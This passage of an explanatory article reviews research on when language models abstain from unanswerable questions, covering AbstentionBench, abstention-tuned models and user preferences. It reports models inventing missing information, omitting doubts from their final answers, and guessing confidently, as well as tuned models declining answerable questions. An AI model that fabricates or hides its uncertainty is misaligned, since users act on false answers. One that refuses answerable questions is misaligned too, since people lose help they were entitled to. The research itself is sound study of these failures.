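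*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader test, also found that reasoning can discourage abstention. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Some had no known answer, some rested on false premises and others left out essential information. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

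In one comparison of two models with and without extra training in reasoning, the training lowered abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models most heavily. The reasoning-trained models often made up information that was missing from the question. Their written reasoning sometimes contained doubts that they left out of their final answer. Letting them reason for longer generally raised accuracy but lowered abstention further.

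One likely cause is that reasoning training usually rewards models for solving problems with definite answers that a program can check, so they get little practice at recognizing problems that have no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The final stage, which rewarded checkable answers, made abstention worse.

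As in DeclineCraft, model size made almost no difference. Versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. A carefully written system prompt raised abstention, so some of the failure comes from how models interpret their task. The researchers doubt that prompting alone can fix the rest.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is good enough to detect a large drop but not to rank similar models. AbstentionBench also counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions, so the models it tested failed to express even mild doubt about many questions that nobody could answer.

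### Models tuned to abstain

Thakur and colleagues also tested Abstain-R1 and two versions of Trust-Align, which other researchers had trained specifically to abstain. With access to the wiki, Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it started from. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, while the ordinary models in the main test all attempted at least 78.7%. The three tuned models also scored lower on accuracy than the models they started from, because they declined questions that other models answered correctly.

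Several things could explain why the tuned models declined so many answerable questions. They are small, and they were tested on a specialized subject, with search results that often looked relevant but were insufficient. If they had learned to decline whenever a passage didn't plainly contain the answer, they would have declined many questions they could have answered. Abstain-R1 also used a different prompt from its original model, so training may not account for the whole difference between the two.

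For each model, the researchers compared how often it abstained on unanswerable questions with how often it attempted answerable ones. The tuned models did about as well as the best ordinary models would be expected to do at the same level of caution, so training had made them more cautious but not much better at choosing when to be cautious.

### What people prefer and what helps them

Neither benchmark measures how people respond to an answer such as "I don't know." A person may prefer one answer but make a better decision after reading another, so a test of users would have to record both preferences and decisions.

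Kirichenko and colleagues give an example in which the difference could matter a great deal. An owner writes that a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram for her dog, and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that assumes 10 kilograms and answers "50 milligrams" gives her the number she asked for, but if the dog weighs 4 kilograms, that is two and a half times the prescribed dose. A model that asks for the weight gives a less satisfying first reply but leads to the right dose. It could satisfy her sooner by explaining that the dose in milligrams is five times the dog's weight in kilograms.

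People who rate an answer immediately know whether the model declined, but they may not yet know whether the answer was wrong. Their ratings will therefore tend to understate the harm of confident errors. Developers who train a model on these ratings may reward it for guessing, even though the same users would have objected once they learned the guess was wrong.

People rated Wikipedia-based dialogue higher when the model was trained on conversations with the invented anecdotes removed, which suggests that people don't need fabrication to enjoy a conversation. But those raters weren't using the answers to make decisions. Many other preference scores in this field come from language models acting as judges, so they are weak evidence about what people want.

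Which model is more helpful depends on what the user can do when it declines to answer. Suppose someone believes every answer a model gives and looks up every answer it withholds. Over 100 questions like those in AA-Omniscience, they would do about 20 more searches with Gemini 4 Carbon than with Claude Opus 5.5, and end up with about 13 fewer false beliefs. Carbon would be the better choice if acting on a false belief were more than about 1.6 times as bad as having to do a search. That is almost certainly true for a drug dose but may not be for a pub quiz. The same person might still prefer Opus, because it answers 83 of the 100 questions and Carbon answers only 63.

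Whether a model should guess also depends on the task. Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new features for a program, where the programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails.

Users also differ in what they already know. As Thakur and colleagues point out, someone who asks about copper horse armour may know that it has just been added to the game, and so can recognize a premise denial as a mistake. An AI agent that passes the question to another model may not notice the mistake, and could then plan as if the armour gave no protection. For an agent, a plain statement of what is missing is probably more useful than a smooth reply, because the agent can then search again.

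Researchers could test whether the replies people prefer are also the ones that help them by giving people the same questions with one of three replies: a confident guess, the same guess marked as uncertain, or a statement that the model doesn't know. Participants would rate the reply, make a decision with the option of checking another source, and rate the reply again after learning the truth. If people made better decisions with marked guesses than with either alternative, developers would have a reason to keep the guess and change only how the model presents it. If people ignored the warning and acted on the guess, withholding it might be safer.
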